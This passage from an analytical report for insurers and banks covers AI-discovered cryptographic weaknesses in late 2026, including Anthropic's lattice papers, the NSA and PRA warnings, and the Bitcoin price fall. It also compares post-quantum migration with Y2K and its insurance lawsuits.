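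Anthropic's July attack on HAWK was a break of this kind. CyberScoop reported that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the lost security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack could not have cost an insurer anything.

The November result does not break ML-KEM even in this looser sense. At the sizes in use, the new attack requires more computing resources than the old ones, so the most efficient known attack on ML-KEM did not change. The result did change a belief about much larger structured lattices. A theorist might reasonably say that Anthropic had broken that belief, and one of the researchers who saw the work early told NPR that it came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter". But the Insurance Business headline was about a standard, and Ryan answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards.

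An underwriter would probably take "breaks" to mean that a criminal can now read a policyholder's data, but even a workable attack might not make that possible. If the attack cost $100 million per key, a government might use it on a rival's diplomatic messages, but no thief would spend that much on a dental practice's patient files. The underwriter needs to know who could afford the attack and which policyholders have data worth the price. If the attack were cheap, the underwriter would also have to consider how many policyholders could suffer losses at once, because the main browsers already support ML-KEM.

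The evidence from 30 November does not support this meaning either. Nobody could use the attack to read encrypted data, so policyholders had no breach to investigate and their customers had no reason to sue. Cyber policies do not normally pay out when an encryption method becomes less trustworthy in theory, and a company that replaces its encryption as a precaution should expect to pay for the change itself.

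The second half of the headline is easier to defend. An insurer now has a better reason to ask how quickly an applicant could replace ML-KEM, since the review group expects the attack to improve. If an improved version ever worked at real sizes, it could expose connections recorded years earlier, including those protected by ML-KEM. Adding an elliptic curve would not protect them, since the same machine could break that too. On 4 December Insurance Business asked which policy pays when a thief decrypts stolen data years after the theft.

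## 1 to 5 December: warnings to banks, a second set of findings and the digital-asset market

In the five days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, British and American officials warned organisations about their encryption. The warnings were mainly about weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had each found in cryptography the internet already uses. Both companies had told the US government about these weaknesses without publishing the details. Several news reports presented the warnings as a response to the lattice papers.

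The lattice papers give banks a reason to doubt, in the long run, the encryption they plan to adopt, while the undisclosed findings are a reason to replace their present encryption sooner. Someone who confused the two could easily conclude that the new standards had failed and that the upgrade should wait, which is the opposite of what officials advised.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
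|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Subject | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some of the cryptography that now protects the internet |
| What is public | Four papers, from 30 November | Their existence and a few general facts, from 2 to 5 December |
| Effect on the new standards | None at the key sizes in use | None, according to the companies |
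| Cited in the US advisory of 2 December | No | Yes |

### The warning to British banks

The first of these warnings came on Tuesday 1 December from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its chief executive, Katharine Braddick, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that she was "very concerned" about possible weaknesses in cryptography, as Seers reported in *UK Watchdog Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cryptography Risks* (2026). She said regulators had thought of decryption as a danger from quantum computing, but "now it seems it's a risk arising from frontier AI".

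Braddick wanted banks to develop contingency plans for protecting their encryption from rapid advances in AI, but Seers doesn't detail what the plans should contain. A contingency plan normally deals with a sudden failure, so for encryption it might set out which services a bank would suspend if an encryption method became unsafe, how staff would confirm large payments by another route, and who could order an emergency change of keys. The banks' existing timetables, which run to 2030 or 2035, depend on the old methods staying safe until the replacements are ready. Few banks had concrete plans even for that gradual change, so many probably have none for a sudden failure.

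The lattice papers do not seem to have prompted the warning. Anthropic had published them late the previous evening, so Braddick could have known about them, but Seers mentions them only as a separate development. Seers gives the background as the weekend's rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, which by then appeared unfounded. Braddick's remark also does not fit the papers well, because the attack they describe would need an enormous quantum computer.

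Charlie Nunn, the chief executive of Lloyds Bank, had already said his bank saw no immediate security concerns from recent advances in AI-assisted mathematics. Nunn was describing the bank's position that day, so he was not necessarily disagreeing with Braddick, who was asking what banks would do if it changed.

She also told the committee that the Bank of England's new Systemic Resilience Council would hold its first meeting on 2 December. The council brings together regulators and the heads of large financial firms and the companies that run markets and payment systems. It could help here, since no bank can switch off an old encryption method while its partners still depend on it.

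### The US advisory and the eight companies

On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to PQC. It recommended that organisations inventory their public-key methods, modernise the systems that issue and check digital certificates, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and move web connections to TLS 1.3 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Under an existing rule, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

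None of this binds an ordinary bank, but a bank has to take much the same steps, and the January rule gives suppliers that sell to both governments and banks a reason to have their products ready. In November the NSA had also joined Australian and US cyber security agencies in publishing a list of questions for organisations to ask their vendors about post-quantum readiness. The list may be more useful to a bank than the advisory, since so much of a bank's encryption is built into products it buys.

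The advisory's opening, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, gave a new reason to hurry. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA wrote that these discoveries, alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

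The NSA also issued a milder statement that day with CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Otto quotes the three agencies as writing that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents.

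The joint statement and the NSA advisory are probably compatible. The joint statement concerns how soon and how widely harm might occur, and the advisory how serious it could be. The NSA was also writing for people who guard military and intelligence secrets, which foreign governments have the resources to attack and which may have to stay secret for decades. Most retailers have less to worry about. Still, an underwriter who read only the advisory would have been much more alarmed than one who read only the joint statement.

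Late that night, eight technology companies backed the government's advice in a two-sentence statement, which Anthropic published as *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They supported moving to NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible" and said they were helping organisations and governments do the same. They set no deadline and did not mention the discoveries.

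No bank or insurer signed, but banks depend on several of the signatories, which make the main browsers and phones and run much of the cloud computing that banks rent. A connection can use ML-KEM only if both ends support it. If these companies move quickly, some of a bank's public connections could gain post-quantum protection by default, as probably happened to many of the companies in Black Kite's count.

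Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was much more dramatic, writing on X that his company had received a briefing on "something", that it was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details. In reply to a question, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be affected. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the BBC that Prince's initial post was "grotesquely irresponsible", as Young reported in *Eight tech giants urge encryption upgrade after NSA warning on AI* (2026). Prince later qualified the post, writing that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time before any techniques came out.

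British officials were calmer. Tsai quotes a report in The Register that they had confirmed the existence of an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat, and Downing Street told the public there was "no imminent risk". Martin pointed out that the NCSC had not changed its guidance, under which organisations should have an initial plan by 2028, complete the most urgent steps by 2031 and finish by 2035. Richard Horne, who now runs the NCSC, recommended a "measured approach" for most organisations but wanted those with sensitive data or critical systems, which clearly include large banks, to speed up.

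### How the two matters became one story

Otto's article describes the advisory as following Anthropic's disclosures about ML-KEM and ML-DSA and does not identify a second set of findings. Alspach (2026), in *Tech Giants Back Push To 'Accelerate' Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*, similarly describes the companies' statement as following Anthropic's research, and quotes a security executive who took Anthropic's disclosure as "a real reminder" of what was coming.

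The NSA's advisory told organisations to adopt post-quantum methods faster, which the agency would hardly have done if it had been worried about the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The advisory was easy to mistake for a response to the papers because it came out less than two days after them and also concerned AI and encryption.

Cyber security experts noticed this before the companies confirmed anything. *NSA and Big Tech Sound Alarm Over AI Threat to Encryption* (Satter, 2026) gives their two reasons: outside cryptographers had said the lattice result had little practical impact, and the NSA was worried about cryptography "currently in use". The first reason is stronger, because an attack that cannot work at real key sizes would not normally lead to an urgent advisory. The main browsers already support ML-KEM, which is lattice-based, so the NSA's phrase could also cover lattice encryption.

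Insurance Journal, a US trade magazine, carried Satter's Reuters story on 4 December, so its readers had a fairly good account of the distinction, although neither company had yet spoken publicly about the second set of findings.

Satter also relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA was not affected. Two days later the companies confirmed that they had found the flaws, but they have not confirmed that RSA is unaffected. Prince's advice to treat both RSA and elliptic curves as suspect does not settle this either. A bank can decide what to do without knowing, since large quantum computers would break both and official policy is already to replace both.

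### NIST and the dates for retiring old methods

On Thursday 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results in Anthropic's lattice papers and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. This was useful to banks because the NSA's advisory had left open whether NIST still trusted ML-KEM. A bank told to move to ML-KEM quickly, three days after reading that the mathematics behind it had been weakened, would want to know that.

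NIST also thought its timetable might need review. It said it was "both prudent and urgent" for NIST and other cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI was improving the tools for analysing encryption.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's final plan for the transition only five weeks earlier, in October. The plan kept the dates banks were already planning around, 2030 for deprecating RSA and elliptic-curve methods and 2035 for disallowing them. Federal agencies have earlier milestones, 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

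Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan's 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size, so a bank cannot gain time by lengthening its keys. NIST also confirmed that products using hybrid key exchange can qualify under FIPS 140, the US government's certification scheme for cryptographic products, so a bank that buys only certified products can still choose hybrids. Hybrids still give extra protection despite both sets of findings, although they would give less if the older method in the pair turned out to be one of those with an undisclosed weakness.

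An earlier deprecation date would catch many banks mid-upgrade. The G7's expert group had suggested that financial firms upgrade their most critical systems between 2030 and 2032. If NIST moved its first date from 2030 to 2028, a bank following the G7 schedule could spend up to four years running critical systems on methods NIST discouraged. The bank would not be breaking any NIST rule, but it might have to justify the delay to a supervisor or an insurer.

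### The companies confirm the second set of findings

Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up the main confusion on Saturday 5 December by confirming that the government's 2 December announcement referred to weaknesses their researchers had found separately, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

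The weaknesses affect "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but the companies did not name the methods. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish how or exactly when they reached them. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, which agrees with the three-agency statement and with British officials, but outsiders cannot check this. The Rupture Brief complained that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

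The companies said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics" and had always existed. A programmer's mistake in one product exposes only that product's users, and the maker can usually issue a patch. But a weakness in the mathematics of a method can affect every product that uses it, however carefully the programmers worked. This matters for accumulation risk because policyholders that share no supplier could still suffer losses together.

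The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect encrypted messages, signatures or both, so insurers cannot tell whether stolen data has become easier to read. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, points out that AI, rather than a quantum computer, found the flaws. This is perhaps the week's most important new fact for insurers, because most of their discussion of delayed decryption had tied it to the arrival of a quantum computer. They now have a reason to consider earlier dates as well.

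Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish upgrading their own systems several years from now. They now aim to finish by the middle of 2027, and to upgrade their most critical systems before the rest. On 3 December, Cloudflare moved its completion date from 2029 to 2027. Companies with direct knowledge of the findings have therefore set dates at least three years ahead of the banks' main deadlines. These dates are probably better evidence of how seriously the companies take the problem than the careful wording of the statements. But they are a poor guide to how fast a bank could move, because an AI company has no cash machines or shop terminals to replace and few systems as old as a bank's.

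Banks and their trade bodies made few public statements about these developments during the week, and none equivalent to the eight companies' statement. Nunn's reassurance on 1 December came before the US advisory and concerned advances in AI-assisted mathematics in general. Speaking about cyberattacks in general, Claudia Buch, the European Central Bank's chief supervisor, told European lawmakers that attacks on euro-zone banks had jumped over the past year, but that what banks needed to do about them had "not really changed".

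Banks rarely discuss their security in public, and they had little to add about findings they had not seen. Their silence therefore does not show that they were either well prepared or unconcerned.

### Coinbase and the fall in Bitcoin

Cryptocurrency firms reacted faster and more openly. On the morning of 3 December, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, published a memo telling staff that the exchange had declared a "Code Red" to speed up its post-quantum protections (Roberts, *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, 2026). Five days earlier, Coinbase had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat. Armstrong said the work had become more urgent because further discoveries might shorten the time available. He also cited the company's years of preparation. Nobody reported a theft.

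By then the price of Bitcoin had already dropped. Roberts reports that it fell nearly 15% after the US warnings, from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000, then recovered slightly on Thursday afternoon. By Saturday 5 December it was about $43,300, according to The Rupture Brief, or roughly 28% below its level before the warnings. It rose to nearly $44,700 that day but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The joint statement did not reveal whether the weaknesses affected the kind of mathematics Bitcoin uses, so it gave investors no firm reason to buy again.

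Fears about encryption explain at least part of this fall, but other news may have contributed, particularly after Thursday. Holders' realised losses also depended on what they had paid and whether they sold. Somebody who bought a coin at $60,000 and sold it at $51,000 lost $9,000, while somebody who bought at the same price and kept the coin had not realised a loss. Somebody who had bought years earlier at $10,000 could still sell at a large profit.

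Two events probably made traders more nervous. In the hours after the US warning, somebody moved 200 bitcoins, worth more than $10 million, out of four wallets that had been inactive for about 17 years. Worried traders could have seen this as the first theft by someone who had broken the wallets' signatures. But the coins went to a more modern type of wallet, which Roberts took as a sign that a long-standing owner wanted better security. Prince then made his remark about RSA and elliptic curves. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves, and cryptocurrency executives objected. Roberts found no evidence that anyone had broken Bitcoin's encryption.

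On 4 December, PYMNTS's *Crypto's AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) reported that companies were rushing to protect digital assets, but that investors might not wait for them to finish, so prices could fall before any thefts occurred.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. If a bitcoin would be worth $60,000 if its security held and nothing if it failed, investors who believed there was a 15% chance of failure would pay about 85% of $60,000, or $51,000, even if no bitcoin had been stolen. Real investors do not agree on a single probability, and many sell because they expect others to sell, which could push the price down further.

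Cyber policies may pay for a breach and sometimes for theft, but they would not normally cover a fall in an asset's market price. Lenders can be more exposed. A firm that lent $40,000 against one bitcoin when it was worth $60,000 had $20,000 of protection against a fall in the price. At $43,300 it had $3,300 left, and would probably have demanded more collateral or sold the coin. If many lenders sold at once, they could lower the price further.

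### Elliptic curves, ML-KEM and ML-DSA in Bitcoin

Bitcoin is exposed mainly through its signatures. Its record of every payment, called the blockchain, is public, so nobody has to agree on a key to encrypt it, and ML-KEM is used only to agree on keys. Even a complete failure of ML-KEM would not let a thief spend another person's bitcoins.

A coin's owner spends it by signing a message with a private key. The network's computers check the signature against the owner's public key and accept the payment if the two match. A thief who could calculate the private key from the public one could sign a payment to himself. The network's computers could not distinguish it from a genuine payment, and no bank could reverse it. Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, and Shor's algorithm would make this calculation practical on a large enough quantum computer.

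Some coins are more exposed than others. In Bitcoin's early years, the blockchain often showed the owner's public key. Many later types of address show only a hash, a short fingerprint of the key, until the owner first spends from that address. A thief with the right computer could start work immediately on a visible public key but could do very little with only a hash. The owner of 17-year-old coins therefore has good reason to move them, even without knowing about the undisclosed findings.

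Bitcoin's problem therefore differs somewhat from that of a bank whose encrypted traffic somebody has recorded, because Bitcoin has no secret payment record to decrypt later. A thief can look up the exposed public keys once a suitable machine becomes available, but an owner who moves the coins to a safe address before then leaves nothing to steal at the old one.

An exchange such as Coinbase has both problems. Its customers send passwords and identity documents over web connections, which ML-KEM can help protect, and the coins it holds for them depend on private signing keys. If somebody decrypted the recorded web traffic, the exchange might face privacy claims years later, but somebody who forged a signature could empty a wallet within minutes. An insurer covering an exchange would need to ask about the two risks separately.

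ML-DSA is an obvious candidate to replace Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures, since NIST has standardised it, but its smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes long, compared with about 64 to 72 bytes for the ones Bitcoin uses now. Space on the blockchain is limited, so unless the network found a way to save or add space, fewer payments would fit and fees would probably rise. SLH-DSA, the standard that avoids lattices, has even larger signatures, of at least 7,856 bytes.

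The lattice papers make this choice a little harder. To change Bitcoin's signatures, developers have to write new rules, and most of the network has to agree to adopt them because no central authority can order the change. Each owner also has to move their coins to a new type of address. Owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins, and some others will not hear about the change in time. If Bitcoin adopted ML-DSA and somebody later improved Anthropic's attack until it worked at real key sizes, the network would have to repeat this process.

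That possibility is a reason for Bitcoin's developers to support a second kind of post-quantum signature from the beginning, so that owners of large, rarely moved holdings could choose SLH-DSA and pay the higher fees. The case for staying with elliptic curves remains weak, because a far smaller quantum computer would break them.

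## 2 December: Global Finance's comparison with the year 2000 problem

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the corporate finance magazine Global Finance published Daly's (2026) *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*. Daly wrote that the research could lead to corporate repair projects "on a scale not seen since Y2K", the year 2000 problem. He also wrote that the attack posed no immediate threat, and he repeated the review group's advice to keep upgrading and the NSA's call to hurry.

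Most of the work Daly describes was coming anyway, because companies have to replace RSA and elliptic-curve methods whatever happens to lattices. Daly's opening makes the papers sound like the cause of all of it, and mentions this replacement only further down, as "an additional challenge". Replacing those methods is the main challenge, and the papers add the possibility that companies will have to do part of it twice.

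### The date fault and what it cost

A megabyte of computer memory cost $3 million in 1970 and $5 in 1998, according to James (2025) in *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*. To save memory, programmers stored years as two digits, so 1988 became 88. Many programs would read the year 2000, stored as 00, as 1900. A bank's computer calculating interest on a loan from July 1999 to July 2000 might therefore get a term of minus 99 years.

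Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting these dates, and very few serious failures followed. According to TechTarget's *Is post-quantum cryptography the next Y2K?*, some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while others concluded that the repairs had worked.

Daly reports that Gartner, a technology research company, estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. He cites a report from Citigroup's research institute for the equivalent in today's money, roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion. Citi Institute's *Quantum Threat* (2026) contains both ranges, but it attributes the original one to unnamed "estimates" rather than to Gartner, and its endnote cites a page from the National Museum of American History. James credits Gartner with the $600 billion figure but describes it as the cost to the United States alone.

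Later figures were lower. In February 2000 the rating agency Standard & Poor's put the cost at about $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (2000). A New York Times report from New Year's Day 2000 put it at more than $250 billion. The bottom of Gartner's range was therefore probably closer to the truth than the top. Citi's conversion roughly doubles the original amounts, so the Standard & Poor's figure would be about $400 billion today.

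All of these are Y2K costs, not forecasts for encryption. Citi called the bill for new encryption "potentially much larger" and thought it could be spread less evenly between industries, but gave no total. It was writing in January 2026, ten months before the lattice papers, about replacing RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody quoted in Daly's article estimated the cost of replacing ML-KEM or ML-DSA as well.

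### Horvath's claims

Daly's main source, Gartner analyst Mark Horvath, called the result the first case in which a quantum computer could break an existing algorithm "that we thought could not be broken". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Shor's algorithm did the same to RSA in 1994, and Daly's article mentions it a few paragraphs later.

Horvath presumably meant algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, but the claim is still too strong. A quantum computer running the new attack would not break ML-KEM, because the attack needs computation on a scale that the Cryptography Incident Review Group called "galactic".

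Post-quantum methods had also failed before, sometimes much more badly. The candidate SIKE was broken in an hour on a laptop, which made it useless. This does not strictly contradict Horvath, since the attacker used an ordinary computer. But for a company choosing its encryption, an attack that anyone with a laptop can run is considerably worse than one that needs a quantum computer.

The November result stands out because its target, unlike SIKE, is already in use. Horvath was more accurate when he said that AI had found mathematics that could "in theory" break the cryptography "that we're all moving to", although even this depends on someone greatly improving the attack.

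He went on to list systems that a successful attack on digital signatures could affect:

- authentication tokens
- digital certificates
- cloud key management
- cryptocurrencies and blockchains
- digital wallets
- message validation

An authentication token is a signed pass that a computer issues when an employee logs in, so that she can use other systems without entering her password again. A digital certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company. Anyone who could forge these signatures could pose as the employee or the company.

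Few of these systems use ML-DSA yet, so Horvath's list is better read as a guide to what would be at risk after the upgrade.

Gartner's own advice leaves most of that work until late. At a conference in June, Gartner (2026) divided the upgrade into three waves. Companies would first strengthen symmetric encryption and change their key exchange. They would then upgrade internal certificate systems and the tamper-resistant devices that hold private keys. Digital signatures would come last, starting with those that must remain valid for a long time, and might require new hardware. A company following this order still has time to consider the lattice papers before it chooses a signature method. It could, for example, use SLH-DSA for documents that must stay valid for decades.

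Horvath also told Daly that replacing signatures is "not just a patch" but "a complete rethink of fundamental aspects of your IT infrastructure". That is fair for many systems. Google Cloud warns that larger signatures may force companies to change data formats in their databases and applications, and compares this to Y2K. A database field that allows 72 bytes for a signature cannot store a 2,420-byte ML-DSA signature, much as a two-digit field cannot store the year 2000. Horvath's description fits key exchange on public websites less well, since a cloud provider can often make that change for its customers.

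Horvath compared companies' reactions to the five stages of grief. He said only about 15% of the companies working with Gartner had reached some form of acceptance, meaning that they took the threat seriously, had set aside money and had begun the work. Daly does not report how many companies Gartner counted or how it judged them. Gartner's clients pay for advice on technology, so they may well be further ahead than other companies. Gartner would also benefit if the remaining 85% decided they needed help.

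### An old comparison

Writers had been comparing quantum code-breaking with Y2K for at least eight years. Fortune (2018) called it a "latter-day Y2K" that some experts expected within the decade. In *Quantum computing*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, Peter Bordow, who led quantum technology research at Wells Fargo, said "a Y2K-level event" was coming. "We just don't know what the end date is," he added. In another Risk.net article, *Banks may spend 'billions' to stop quantum hacking threat*, Andersen Cheng, who had worked on JP Morgan's Y2K response, recalled what the bank had spent.

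Wadhwa had also made the comparison for insurance readers in *Quantum Computers*, on the site Insurance Thought Leadership, and warned that whoever built the first capable machine might keep quiet and collect information. In *The new millennium bug*, Desbonnet, Van Velzen and Neelakantaiah (2023), three executives at the consultancy Capgemini, called the quantum problem "Y2Q". They thought it resembled Y2K but differed in more serious ways, including the source of the threat and the solution. Gartner had written in *Begin Transitioning to Post-Quantum Cryptography Now* that the change would take "more work than preparing for Y2K".

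Capgemini and Gartner both sell help with large technology projects, and Y2K was very profitable for such firms. This may help explain why the comparison is popular, though it doesn't make the comparison wrong.

These earlier writers worried that the old encryption would fail. Companies facing that problem knew what to install and had to find the time and money to do it. Daly applied the comparison to a possible failure of the replacement, which is a harder problem and less like Y2K.

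### What the two problems share

Fixing Y2K and replacing encryption both require a company to search almost all of its computer systems. GTE, a large American telephone company that later became part of Verizon, published an internal report on Y2K in 1994 and set up an office to manage the repairs in 1995, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company* (Chertoff, 2004). It then worked through five phases, from explaining the problem to staff to putting tested systems into service. GTE's planners warned that they had to consider hardware, operating systems, other companies' software and the data passing between systems all at once. A bank replacing its encryption has to consider a similar list.

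In both cases, the work is hard to justify to a board because companies have to spend the money before anything has gone wrong, and if they succeed, nothing happens. A finance director who paid for Y2K repairs found out within a few weeks of New Year whether they had worked, but one who approves $50 million for new encryption may never learn whether it prevented a theft.

### Where the comparison breaks down

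Nearly everyone who made the comparison noticed that encryption has no fixed deadline. Physics World's *The quantum Y2K moment* called the quantum version "fuzzier". Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA also keep falling. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, cites a 2012 estimate of a billion. Daly reports that researchers at the California Institute of Technology lowered the figure in 2026 to between 10,000 and 20,000, a number IBM expects to reach in 2029 or 2030. These estimates may not all assume the same kind of machine. Membrey notes that the best machines with low enough error rates still have hundreds of qubits.

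NIST's dates for retiring the old methods partly make up for the missing deadline. Gartner expects companies to change their encryption whether or not quantum computers become a real threat, and official dates are one reason they might. But officials can bring these dates forward, which was not possible with the year 2000 deadline.

The fixed date and limited scope made Y2K costs fairly predictable. In 1996 GTE expected to spend $361 million, and the court later put the cost at about $350 million. A bank starting to replace its encryption today would struggle to forecast its costs as accurately, particularly because it may have to replace ML-KEM a few years after installing it.

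Testing for the year 2000 problem was also easier, because a company could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what happened. A bank can test whether its new encryption works and whether its partners' systems accept it, but TechTarget points out that nobody can test it against a quantum computer that does not exist yet.

Encryption also has adversaries, which the Y2K problem did not. The Y2K fault affected any unrepaired program, whoever owned it, and its effects were usually visible. A thief looks for the system that a bank forgot to upgrade and has every reason to hide a successful attack. Repairing 99% of a company's date-handling programs removed most of its Y2K problem, but upgrading 99% of its encrypted connections may leave the most valuable one exposed.

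For many companies, though, the threat from attackers is less alarming than the year 2000 problem was. The first code-breaking machines will be scarce and expensive, so their owners will probably target governments and large banks first. A small manufacturer had to fix its date problems by the end of 1999, like everyone else. It will probably have longer than those first targets to replace its encryption, and its software suppliers may do much of the work.

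Fixing a problem late does much more harm if data has already been stolen. A company that missed a date fault in 1999 could repair the program in January and correct the affected records, and the harm would mostly end there. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells connections with post-quantum encryption, but he is right that once data is on somebody else's hard drive, "nobody can go back and upgrade it".

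Daly's version of the comparison is weakest on whether the repair will last. A program that stores four-digit years will work until the end of 9999, but the lattice papers are a reminder that ML-KEM has no such guarantee. Suppose a bank spends $60 million on finding its encryption and making it easy to change, and $40 million on installing ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If somebody later breaks both, the bank might have to repeat only the $40 million of installation work. A bank that wrote the new methods permanently into each system would have to redo nearly everything. For companies that have not yet started, the papers are therefore a better reason to spend the money differently than to double the budget.

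### Who paid for Y2K

Companies largely paid for their own repairs, but some tried to pass the cost to insurers. Standard & Poor's warned that if policyholders recovered even part of the total repair cost, the losses could become a meaningful issue for the insurance industry.

A few insurers sold special Y2K policies. James recounts that American International Group (AIG) was the first, in early 1997, and that one version charged premiums as high as 80%, with rebates that depended on losses. She knew of a $100 million policy that Fidelity had bought for $75 million. Before any rebate, the most the insurer could lose on it was $25 million plus expenses. AIG withdrew its policy in August 1998 because the customers most likely to claim were the ones buying it, a problem called adverse selection, and an AIG executive complained of getting "desperate people".

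Most companies had only their ordinary property insurance. Insurers began asking them to accept explicit Y2K exclusions, and GTE alleged that some of its insurers cancelled policies when it refused. Policyholders without such an exclusion could turn to the sue-and-labour clause, an old provision from marine insurance that repays the cost of preventing a larger insured loss, for example by throwing cargo overboard to keep a ship afloat. Companies argued that reprogramming computers before 2000 similarly prevented a larger loss.

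About 18 companies besides Xerox were seeking Y2K costs from insurers by the end of 2000, according to Insurance Journal (2000). Three of the resulting cases went as follows:

| Policyholder | Repair costs at issue | Court and date | Main reasons the insurers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox | $138 million | New York trial court, December 2000 | Xerox gave notice too late |
| Port of Seattle | $10 million to $11 million | Washington Court of Appeals, May 2002 | The fault lay in the Port's own software, and any loss would have come after the policies ended |
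| GTE | About $350 million | US Court of Appeals, Third Circuit, June 2004 | The policies excluded faulty design and faults inherent in the property |

Xerox lost the first of these cases to be decided, but the court did not rule on the sue-and-labour clause itself. Xerox sued for $183 million in 1999, according to FindLaw's *Insurance Coverage For Y2K Costs*. The other two cases are more useful for understanding what insurance is for.

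#### Port of Seattle

The Port of Seattle argued that the date fault was a computer virus, which its 1997 and 1998 insurance policies covered. In *Port of Seattle v. Lexington Insurance*, Agid (2002) rejected this because, unlike a virus, a two-digit date does not copy itself into other programs.

Agid also held that the fault was an "inherent vice", the insurance term for a quality in property that causes damage to it. The Port had argued that the cause was external, since nothing would go wrong until the date changed. She compared the dispute to an earlier case about porous bricks that crumbled when rainwater froze inside them. Although the frost was external, sound bricks would have survived it.

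The sue-and-labour claim failed because of timing. The Port spent the money in 1997 and 1998 to prevent losses that would begin on 1 January 2000, after its policies had expired. The insurers would not have had to pay for those losses, so they did not have to reimburse the Port for preventing them.

Business Insurance's *Court denies coverage in Y2K sue-and-labor suit* (2002) reported that about a dozen cases were still pending. A lawyer who had represented insurers called the ruling "the nail in the coffin". A lawyer for policyholders expected other courts to rule on the issue and pointed out that state appeals rulings usually carry less weight than federal ones.

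#### GTE

GTE had sued in 1999 and lost in a federal trial court in 2003. The trade press put GTE's repair costs at $381 million, somewhat above the appeals court's figure. A policyholders' lawyer quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Dodge $381 M Y2K Bullet* (2003) thought that gaps in GTE's evidence had influenced the result and that a sue-and-labour claim might succeed in a case with different facts.

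GTE's policies expressly covered damage to computer data but excluded the cost of correcting a defective design. GTE argued that two-digit dates had been standard practice. Chertoff, writing for the appeals court, thought this made no difference. If using the best system available at the time were enough to avoid the exclusion, he wrote, "virtually every business upgrade" would become an insurable risk.

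GTE also argued that it faced an external threat, because its computers exchanged data with other companies' systems. Chertoff answered with the example of a dam that collapses when the water reaches an entirely predictable level. He reasoned that the problem is the dam, because dams exist to hold water. He contrasted this with a Y2K fault that disabled a fire protection system. If the building then burned down, the fire would be an external event. GTE's lawyer agreed that insurance would then pay for the building but not for redesigning the software.

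### Could insurance pay for new encryption?

None of these rulings concerned encryption, so applying them to it is an inference, and the policy's wording would decide a real case. The courts were also interpreting property insurance from the 1990s, while a company today might look first to its cyber policy. Even so, a policyholder would find much of the courts' reasoning hard to rebut.

Timing is an obstacle. Suppose a bank spends $20 million in 2027 to protect itself against a quantum computer that arrives in 2034. On Agid's reasoning, the 2027 insurer owes nothing, because the loss would come years after its policy ended. The clauses in these cases also required the loss to be "actual or imminent". FindLaw's *Insurance Coverage for Year 2000 Compliance Expenses* argued that most Y2K repairs could not meet that standard, even though their deadline was much closer. The bank could reply that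 thieves are copying its traffic in 2027, so the upgrade prevents an incident during the policy. It would then have to persuade a court that copying data nobody can yet read is already an insured loss.

An insurer could also call RSA's weakness a design defect. The bank would answer that everybody used RSA and regulators accepted it, but GTE made a similar argument about two-digit dates and lost.

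The bank's better argument is that a thief, unlike the calendar, comes from outside. Chertoff noted in passing that a computer virus might present a different question from Y2K. His dam example still favours the insurer, since encryption exists to keep thieves out as a dam exists to hold back water. But the dam in his example failed at a predictable level. Researchers have been predicting a quantum attack on RSA for more than thirty years, so a planned upgrade looks like strengthening a dam against ordinary rain. A sudden improvement in Anthropic's attack, or the publication of one of the undisclosed weaknesses, would be more like an unforeseen flood.

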